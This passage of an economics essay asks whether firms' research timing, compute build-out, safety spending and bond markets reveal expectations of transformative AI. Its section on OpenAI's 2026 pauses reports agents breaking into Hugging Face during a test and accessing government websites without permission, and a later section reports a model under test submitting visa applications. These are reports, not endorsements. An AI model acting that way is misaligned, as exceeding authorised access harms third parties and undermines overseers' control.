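A firm that stops its research may also lose the people and experience it needs to use better AI when it arrives. If an idle firm could use only one-seventh of the improvement, its costs would fall at a rate of 10% instead of 70%, and it should start the project now. Waiting until 2028 also won't shorten work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

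The calculation is harder for AI developers because their own research is one of the causes of g. If they all waited for AI to make research cheaper, it would get cheaper much more slowly. AI already seems to speed up their work. In a study in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

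In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining the work of millions of AI researchers at once could limit progress. If some discoveries have to come one after another, a developer that delays its research cannot fully catch up by using more AI later.

### When only research reveals what it is worth

Pindyck's 1993 model of projects with uncertain costs implies that uncertainty can also bring research forward. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use the model to explain why American firms' research spending is steadier over the business cycle than their spending on buildings and equipment.

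Suppose a drug will bring in $100 million if a company completes it. A $10 million trial will reveal whether the remaining work costs $40 million or $160 million, with equal probability. The expected total cost is $110 million, so a company that had to finish the drug once it started should not start. But this company can stop after a bad result, so it will either gain $50 million or lose the $10 million spent on the trial, for an average gain of $20 million. If the remaining cost could instead be $20 million or $180 million, the average gain would rise to $30 million. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the trial more attractive, and the company would learn nothing by waiting.

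By contrast, if a factory's cost depends on something like the price of steel, the firm will learn that price whether or not it builds. Greater uncertainty then makes waiting more attractive, as it does for the project with two possible outcomes.

The model combines the two cases. The firm will receive V once it has completed the project, and C is the cost it expects still to pay. C changes according to

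dC = −I dt + σ[β√(IC) dz + (1 − β)C dw]

Here I is the rate at which the firm spends, σ is the overall level of uncertainty, and dz and dw are independent random shocks. If the firm stops spending, I is zero and the first shock disappears, because nobody is doing the research that would reveal the news. The second shock continues, just as steel prices keep changing whether or not the firm spends. Research projects have a β close to 1 and construction projects have a β close to 0.

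The firm keeps investing as long as C is below some threshold. When β is 1 and the firm does not discount the future, that threshold is

C* = (1 + σ²/2) × V

With σ at 40%, the firm should start even if it expects the project to cost 8% more than it is worth. When β is 0, more uncertainty lowers the threshold, so the firm invests in fewer projects. At some value of β in between, the two effects cancel out. Crouzet and Eberly find that value in a numerical example, but with the same numbers, a firm certain of its costs would be willing to start a 35-year project. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show which real industries have a β above or below that value.

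Crouzet and Eberly's data cover the American private sector from 1950 to 2024. R&D grew from about 1% of the sector's output to about 7%. Its share did not fall noticeably in recessions, and it rose in those of 1982, 1990, 2008 and 2020. They also remove the long-run trends and measure the correlation between each kind of investment and the economy, where 1 means the two always move together and 0 means they are unrelated.

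| Sample | Equipment and structures | R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector, quarterly | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Private sector, annual | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Non-financial corporations, quarterly | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Non-financial corporations, annual | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Listed companies, annual | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Among listed companies, R&D changes over the business cycle mostly because firms adjust their own budgets. Only a little of the change comes from research moving between firms. This supports an explanation based on how individual firms make decisions.

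Crouzet and Eberly's comparison of good and bad times doesn't establish that uncertainty explains the pattern, because they don't measure how uncertain firms were. Recessions also lower sales, tighten credit and reduce what firms lose by moving staff away from production. The economist Gadi Barlevy attributes the pattern to this last effect. Nicholas Bloom, also an economist, finds that R&D does fall in recessions, but later, because research budgets are costly to adjust. A late fall would weaken the same-quarter correlation between R&D and the economy even if the eventual cut were large. R&D is also still positively correlated with the economy, so uncertainty at best explains why firms protect research, not why they would expand it in every downturn.

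A firm can resolve some of its uncertainty about AI by waiting, and has to do research to resolve the rest. A bank will learn how good next year's models are whether or not it does any research, because AI developers will release them. But it has to run its own experiments to find out whether a model can detect fraud in its records. A bank that became more uncertain about AI could therefore sensibly postpone a new office building and spend more on experiments.

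### How long to train a model

AI developers rarely stop their research to wait for better technology, but they face a similar choice about when to start each training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a deadline. The developer can start early to give the chips more time to work, or wait in order to buy better chips and use better methods.

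If the run starts at time S and the deadline is T, the effective computing per dollar is

H(S) × (T − S)

where H is what a dollar buys on the starting date and grows at a continuous rate g. The product is largest when

T − S = 1/g

If effective computing per dollar grows at a continuous annual rate g, and a training run lasts longer than 1/g years, a shorter run that starts later and finishes on the same day can achieve more. If effective computing per dollar triples every year, g is about 1.1 and the limit is about 11 months. For the same budget, an 11-month run achieves about 50% more effective computing than a two-year run that finishes on the same day. Even a six-month run that starts a year and a half after the two-year run achieves 30% more.

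The answer depends heavily on what improves while the developer waits. With the growth rates Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, better chips alone gave a limit of 3.6 years. Adding better software lowered it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets lowered it to 6.5 months. However, a developer whose budget is growing can add new chips during a run, so it has less reason to wait for more money. An analysis added in May 2026 allows for this and gives a limit of 10.2 months.

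Epoch AI has since updated the calculation, with software improving by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, which gives a limit of 8.6 months on training runs (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). The training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018, so once runs stopped getting longer, developers would need more chips to keep training computing growing at the same pace.

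More recent estimates of progress suggest an even shorter limit. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that software now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The table combines the 49% hardware growth with different rates of software progress.

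| Software progress per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 months |
| 3 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 4.4 months |
| 50 times | 2.8 months |

Ho warns that these measures of software progress are very unreliable. Some of the improvement comes from methods that work much better in larger runs, so a developer that waited a year without increasing its computing power would not get the full benefit. The true limit could therefore be longer than the table suggests.

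Developers do not seem to use this calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship programme at Epoch AI, examines 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, within all but the strictest of the model's limits. But the average run used a type of chip that was about two and a half years old, and shorter runs did not use better chips than longer ones. Researchers in the open-source group EleutherAI said that hardware and software progress are too hard to predict for such planning.

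In a reply, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh improving a model further against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. The limit could still hold, because a model trained for two years would probably be obsolete on release. But a short training run is poor evidence that its developer expects rapid progress, because a developer that only feared its competitors would also want to finish early.

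The model also assumes that chips have no further use after the run. In reality, the owner can use them for the next AI model or to serve customers, so it has less reason to delay buying them. A developer that rents chips has an incentive to wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a very large number for a short time, if enough are available.

### Building computing power in stages

Uncertainty has a stronger effect on the data centres that developers need for research. In September 2025, Epoch AI published an argument that growth in computing power would probably slow soon. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase would earn, so investors are likely to fund perhaps a tenfold increase first, see what it earns, and then decide whether to continue.

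Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $1,000 billion build-out would be worth $1,500 billion if more computing power keeps producing better AI and nothing if it doesn't, and that the chance of success is 30%. Building it all at once would lose $550 billion on average. If a first stage costing $100 billion would reveal whether more computing power still produces better AI, investors could spend the other $900 billion only if it does, and would gain $80 billion on average. As with the drug trial, uncertainty is a reason to pay for the first stage before committing to the rest.

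Each stage also takes longer than the one before. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from planning a project to using it, at different levels of spending.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
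| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and this was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

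More than a year later, the predicted slowdown has not clearly appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. That growth isn't directly comparable with the 2.2, which is based on OpenAI's spending, because a dollar buys more computing power every year. But spending has also accelerated. OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on computing was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

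The figures for the whole industry are less dramatic. The computing power of newly sold chips is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Hyperscalers' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

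Lead times have also been shorter than the argument assumed. The September 2025 article forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to become the world's largest data centre in January 2028. Epoch AI (2025) reviewed construction projects and found that companies can build gigawatt data centres, which use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, in two years or less.

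The record for computing power in a single data centre does fit the idea of growth in stages. It has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, in Memphis, until the second half of 2027. After that, it expects the record to return to its earlier trend. This gap of a year or so looks more like a result of construction schedules than a loss of confidence.

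The data leave open whether the argument will hold in later years. Developers decided on much of the capacity that opened in 2026 before they could see what the previous round would earn. OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. They used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their capacity each year while the world total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster, their growth would then have to slow, even if every manager were certain that AI was about to transform the economy.

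### How long a firm can keep searching for AGI

Research towards AGI may need funding for many years without a clear result. In *Investing in Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) ask how much money and time firms would have to put into it. In most real-options models, a project's value changes smoothly. Theirs also includes sudden jumps, to represent the breakthroughs that raise hopes for AI and the backlashes that have led to "AI winters", periods of little funding.

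The model uses a compound Poisson process, in which the value of research jumps at random times and by random amounts. The best amount of time and money to invest depends on how often jumps occur and how large they are on average. For example, if a breakthrough comes once every five years on average and raises the value of the research by 50%, it adds 10% a year to the expected value. But a firm has a 37% chance of seeing no breakthrough in five years, and a 14% chance of seeing none in ten. If the research costs $2 billion a year, the firm could spend $10 billion or $20 billion without a breakthrough, even if its original estimate was correct.

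Naudé and colleagues conclude that most private entrepreneurs could not afford such a search. They think that if anyone invents AGI, it will most likely be government-funded agencies, a few large corporations, or both. Events since then partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic began as small companies but now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, which few others can match. Governments have played a smaller role in funding the leading models than the conclusion might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic have also sold useful products along the way, so they have not had to fund the whole search from savings. A developer's continued spending on research is therefore weaker evidence of its belief in AGI when customers are paying for each step.

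### Research outside the AI industry

There is little evidence so far that ordinary companies are postponing research because they expect better AI. The studies of AI-positive firms and AI betas looked only at total R&D spending, which can hide a delay.

Suppose a drug company with a research budget of $100 million postpones $20 million of laboratory screening until AI can do it more cheaply, and spends the money on clinical trials instead. Its total R&D spending stays the same, even though its managers have acted on a strong belief about AI. To detect the change, an outsider would need to know which projects the company had postponed and why, and companies rarely publish either.

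Academic researchers' use of AI is easier to see, because many acknowledge it in their papers. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge using language models. Some of the increase may reflect greater willingness to admit using AI. Still, these researchers are using today's models rather than waiting for next year's, as the delay formula predicts for people who risk losing a discovery to a rival. A company with a secure patent faces less of that risk, so it has more reason to wait.

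## Do firms that expect powerful AI spend more on safety?

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that a firm uses to make harm from its AI less likely. It covers research on getting models to do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, security against theft and intrusion, and monitoring of models in use. It also includes the income a firm gives up when it delays a model for safety reasons, although this does not appear in its accounts.

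More powerful AI can do more damage, so preventing accidents becomes more valuable to society. But a firm's own incentive to pay for prevention does not always increase as AI becomes more powerful.

### When a firm bears 5% of the loss

Suppose an AI accident would cost the world $1,000 billion. The developer would bear 5% of that, or $50 billion, through lost sales, lawsuits and a lower share price. The chance of an accident starts at 10%, and the developer can buy safety programmes that each cost $1 billion and halve the remaining risk.

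| Programme | Chance of an accident afterwards | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | $50bn | $2.5bn |
| Second | 2.5% | $25bn | $1.25bn |
| Third | 1.25% | $12.5bn | $0.63bn |
| Fourth | 0.63% | $6.3bn | $0.31bn |
| Fifth | 0.31% | $3.1bn | $0.16bn |
| Sixth | 0.16% | $1.6bn | $0.08bn |
| Seventh | 0.08% | $0.8bn | $0.04bn |

The firm buys two programmes and leaves a 2.5% chance of an accident. Society would want six, which would leave 0.16%.

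Now suppose the managers start to expect much more powerful AI, and the possible damage doubles to $2,000 billion. If the firm still bears 5% of the damage, it buys a third programme. But limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If the company is worth $50 billion, its possible loss was already at that limit, so it still buys only two programmes, though seven would now be best for society.

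Competition can make the firm spend even less. If each programme also delays the firm's next model, and each delay lowers expected profit by $0.5 billion, only the first programme is worth buying. If the managers then expect AI to be four times as profitable, each delay costs $2 billion and the firm buys no programmes, so expecting more from AI has led it to spend less on safety.

The example leaves out some reasons for a firm to be careful. Banks won't buy a model that leaks their customers' records, so some safety work pays for itself. Managers would also suffer personally in a catastrophe, and many of them care about other people.

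### Racing to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which precautions slow a team down. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

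Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when

s = μ/(e × n)

or when s reaches its maximum of 1. The table applies this formula and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams. It sets μ at 2, so the gap between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as the gap between complete safety and none.

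| Teams | Enmity e | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If they know their own capability | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Here the risk rises with more enmity and more information, and generally with more teams. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind can take few precautions without losing the lead, and a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. But if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters enough to the outcome, adding teams can reduce the risk because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win.

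How powerful the teams expect AI to be affects this model mainly through e, and can raise or lower it. A team that expects the winner to take the whole market minds losing more, which raises e and leads the team to take fewer precautions. But a team that thinks a disaster would kill everyone should mind losing to a careful rival much less, which lowers e.

These results depend on the assumption that precautions always slow a firm down and never win customers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts all firms equally. A firm that could escape most of the damage would take more risk than the model predicts.

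Some experimental evidence supports the effect of rivalry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's last move. Playing a game is very different from running an AI company, but the result suggests that a firm's position in the race may affect its precautions as well as its managers' attitude to risk.

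Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast competing labs develop AI when a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the future profits of all. Each lab keeps speeding up until a month's delay by every lab would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one-half, the result is about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all the labs, the whole risk would count and who wins would not matter, so a month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of just 0.25%.

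In Gan's main case, racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% under the common rule. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. When Gan starts from a 25% chance instead, the 8.3% falls to 1.7%. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

Gan also assumes that labs put 5% of their computing power into safety. Raising this to 25% at every lab lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs then shift more computing power into capability research. A larger safety budget can therefore reduce risk less than expected if the extra protection leads the firm to develop AI faster.

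### Decisions that are hard to undo

Safety also depends on how quickly companies adopt a new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a technology whose dangers society learns about over time, and finds that society should adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

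A simplified example shows why. Suppose a technology would earn an industry 1 this year and g next year, but there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, which everyone will find out next year. If it is dangerous, an industry that has already adopted it cannot go back and will suffer damage of 3g, while one that waited can choose not to adopt it. Adopting now is worth 1 + 0.8g − 0.2 × 3g, or 1 + 0.2g, and waiting is worth 0.8g. Society should therefore adopt now only if g is below about 1.7. Faster progress raises both g and the possible damage.

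If the firms in the industry bear 5% of the damage, they will adopt now unless g is above 33. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that firms adopt inefficiently when they ignore part of the harm. In the example, news about the danger arrives even if nobody uses the technology. If people could learn about the danger only by using the technology, society would have a reason to try it in a few industries first.

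*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies real options to the release of AI models. A firm can improve its position with a cheap, reversible patch or with a pivot, such as a new base model, that is more expensive and harder to reverse. It also controls how often it publishes results about performance and safety. Under these assumptions, the firm does best to wait until its position reaches one of two triggers, and to stop publishing briefly just before it acts. Debt can distort the timing of pivots but has little effect on easily reversed patches.

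Buhai's model covers the firm's profits and reputation but not catastrophic harm to outsiders. It is relevant here as a warning about evidence, because a developer that publishes fewer safety results for a month may be preparing a release rather than cutting its safety work.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, is the hardest kind of release to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious fault, which a $500 million test would find. If the developer can switch the model off, the fault would do $2 billion of harm, so the test would save society $100 million on average, less than it costs. If copies have spread widely, the fault would do $40 billion of harm, and the test would save $2 billion on average. But a developer that bears 5% of the harm would save only $100 million of that, so it would skip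 the test.

### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates what the United States should pay if it cares only about people alive today. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

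s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious values are an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, which give spending of about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model lets effectiveness change with spending. In its main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or 23.2% if the risk is 2%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different values. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs, it was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

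One percent of a $30 trillion economy is $300 billion a year, about 40% of the capex that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. It is doubtful that anyone could spend that much on AI safety well at short notice. Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, and Jones's average depends on a guess that all levels of effectiveness between useless and almost perfect are equally likely. Commenting on an earlier version in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2023) praised the paper's boldness but noted the huge uncertainty about such numbers.

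Jones estimates what society should spend on safety, which is little help in predicting what a profit-seeking firm would choose. Most of the benefit of that spending is the survival of people who don't own the firm, which is why Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little that would let outsiders compare their safety spending with Jones's estimate or with each other's. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged that over four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people.

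The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its other researchers elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the computing power it promised.

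Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the 20% would have shrunk to little more than 1% of the company's computing power by the end of 2025, because that computing power grew roughly fourfold a year for two years.

Staffing figures are no easier to compare. Anthropic reported in May 2024 that about 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. The Anthropic figure includes people who protect the company's secrets, which a firm would want to do regardless of its views on catastrophic risk. Kokotajlo's estimate covers a much narrower group and comes from a critic of OpenAI.

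What counts as safety work is also unclear. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company may count the cost as safety and another as product development. Safety's share of a budget can also be misleading when the budget is growing. A developer that triples its computing budget and cuts the safety share from 5% to 4% has more than doubled its safety spending.

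These figures cannot show whether the developers that expect the most from AI spend the most on safety. Outsiders can observe delays more easily than safety spending, and OpenAI delayed its work twice in 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the level of hacking ability that its safety rules treat as especially dangerous. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

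The concern about Astra reveals little about whether OpenAI expects AI to transform the economy, because it was a forecast about hacking by a model that already existed. Still, a developer that expected little from its next model would have had less reason to stop.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again from September 20 to October 1, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced that delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

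Pressure had been building inside and outside OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations and public warnings from former researchers in the weeks before. Sam Altman had discussed a pause coordinated with rival labs, as the race models would predict for a manager who wants to slow down without falling behind. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A training pause costs a company less during such a shortage if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

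OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 averages about $1.5 billion every 11 days. The September pause could have wasted at most that much computing, since it did not cover all of the company's work. Losing time to competitors could have cost more.

It is hard to separate a response to an incident from a change in expectations, because an incident can change expectations. When agents break out of a test, their developer learns that they are more capable than it thought and that its controls are weaker, and either is a good reason to pause. Still, the two pauses came soon after embarrassing incidents, so a wish to protect the company's reputation could explain much of their timing.

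### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. In 2023 it had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would publish regular risk reports, and would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

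Critics objected that this leaves Anthropic to judge when the conditions hold, and that the conditions are least likely to hold in a close race, when restraint matters most. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Gan's model partly supports both sides. If one of three labs slows to the speed set by the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the improvement the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. In the model, acting alone is therefore much less effective than acting together, as Kaplan argued, but it still helps a good deal.

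Amodei said in the same month that a "country of geniuses" could be one to two years away, so an outsider who took the weaker commitment as a sign of weaker expectations would have been wrong. The change also does not show that Anthropic cut its safety spending, because a company can make fewer promises and still hire more safety researchers.

### Auditors promised to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. In December the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls.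 Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, when an independent committee of each company's board should also aim to meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

Government pressure is a likely reason for these promises. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the federal AI task force's first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force then told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The accord also leaves open whether its steps will become law, which gives companies a reason to show that they can regulate themselves.

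All six companies promised to hire an auditor, although their managers' expectations of AI differ, so the promise is almost no evidence of what each company expects. Hiring an auditor also costs little compared with building a data centre. Companies that take the danger more seriously may later distinguish themselves by giving their auditors access to unreleased models or by delaying a profitable release on an auditor's advice.

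## Do financial markets confirm firms' expectations or echo them?

Bond prices are a possible check on the expectations that firms' spending seems to reveal. People who lend money to the US government for 30 years don't need to forestall rivals or defend investments in data centres. If they expect AI to transform the economy, this should affect the interest rate they ask for, whatever AI companies are doing. Share prices are less useful for this purpose because high share prices help to pay for the spending.

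### The interest-rate test

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect everyone to be dead in ten years have no reason to save for later at all. In both cases lenders become scarce, so the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this argument to read long-term real rates as a forecast of transformative AI. The simplest version is

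r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. ρ measures how much they discount the future, including for the yearly chance of dying. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. In an example from Chow and colleagues' original essay, growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise ρ to about 6% and the rate to 8%, even if growth stayed at 2%.

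These examples assume that investors are certain about growth. Suppose instead that they see some chance of growth jumping from 2% to 30% in ten years. If it does, the owner of a 30-year bond will be so rich when the bond matures that its payout will hardly matter. The bond's value today therefore comes almost entirely from the case in which growth stays at 2%.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after ten years | 30-year real rate |
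|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| Certain | 21.7% |

A low 30-year rate is strong evidence that investors are not certain of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they put its chance below 10%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. Chow and colleagues found similar results with inflation forecasts from 89 countries, which let them estimate real rates where no inflation-linked bonds exist.

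There is less evidence on catastrophe, and it comes from individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has measured how interest rates respond to a risk of human extinction.

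Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. Suppose a share will pay a $5 dividend next year, the dividend grows by 2% a year and investors require a 7% return. The share is then worth $100. If growth rises to 3% and θ is 1, the required return rises to 8% and the price stays at $100. If θ is 2, the required return rises to 9% and the price falls to $83.

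### Where real rates stand

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of this rate rose by roughly one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. Based on a survey of professional forecasters, it had fallen by just over two points before the pandemic, so the rise has reversed only about half of the fall.

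If investors were certain of explosive growth, interest rates would rise by far more than one point. Mercatus Center's podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, still discussed why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

### Why rates might stay low anyway

One possible answer is that few investors share those expectations. Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of asset prices, very roughly, as an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. If investors with 2% of the wealth expect 30% growth and everyone else expects 2%, the average is about 2.6%, and the interest rate rises by only half a point.

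Investors who expect transformative AI could bet that real interest rates will rise, but the bet is risky. If the 30-year real rate rises from 1.6% to 3.6%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses 44% of its value, and a short seller makes a large profit. But if the rate first falls to 0.6%, the bond gains 35%, and clients of a fund that shorted it may withdraw their money before rates rise. A bet on extinction is worse, because it pays off only if other investors come to expect extinction early enough for the winnings to be spent.

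The gains from AI may also be unequal. Chow and colleagues reply that people who expect to become very rich would want to spend more now, and that their wealth gives them a large influence on rates. Maresca, whose earlier model had households competing for wealth before AI arrives, disputes this in a 2026 paper. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The gains go to people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to lose from AI, so they save more.

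In Maresca's earlier model, the approach of transformative AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, far above normal, whereas in the later model it pushes rates almost to zero.

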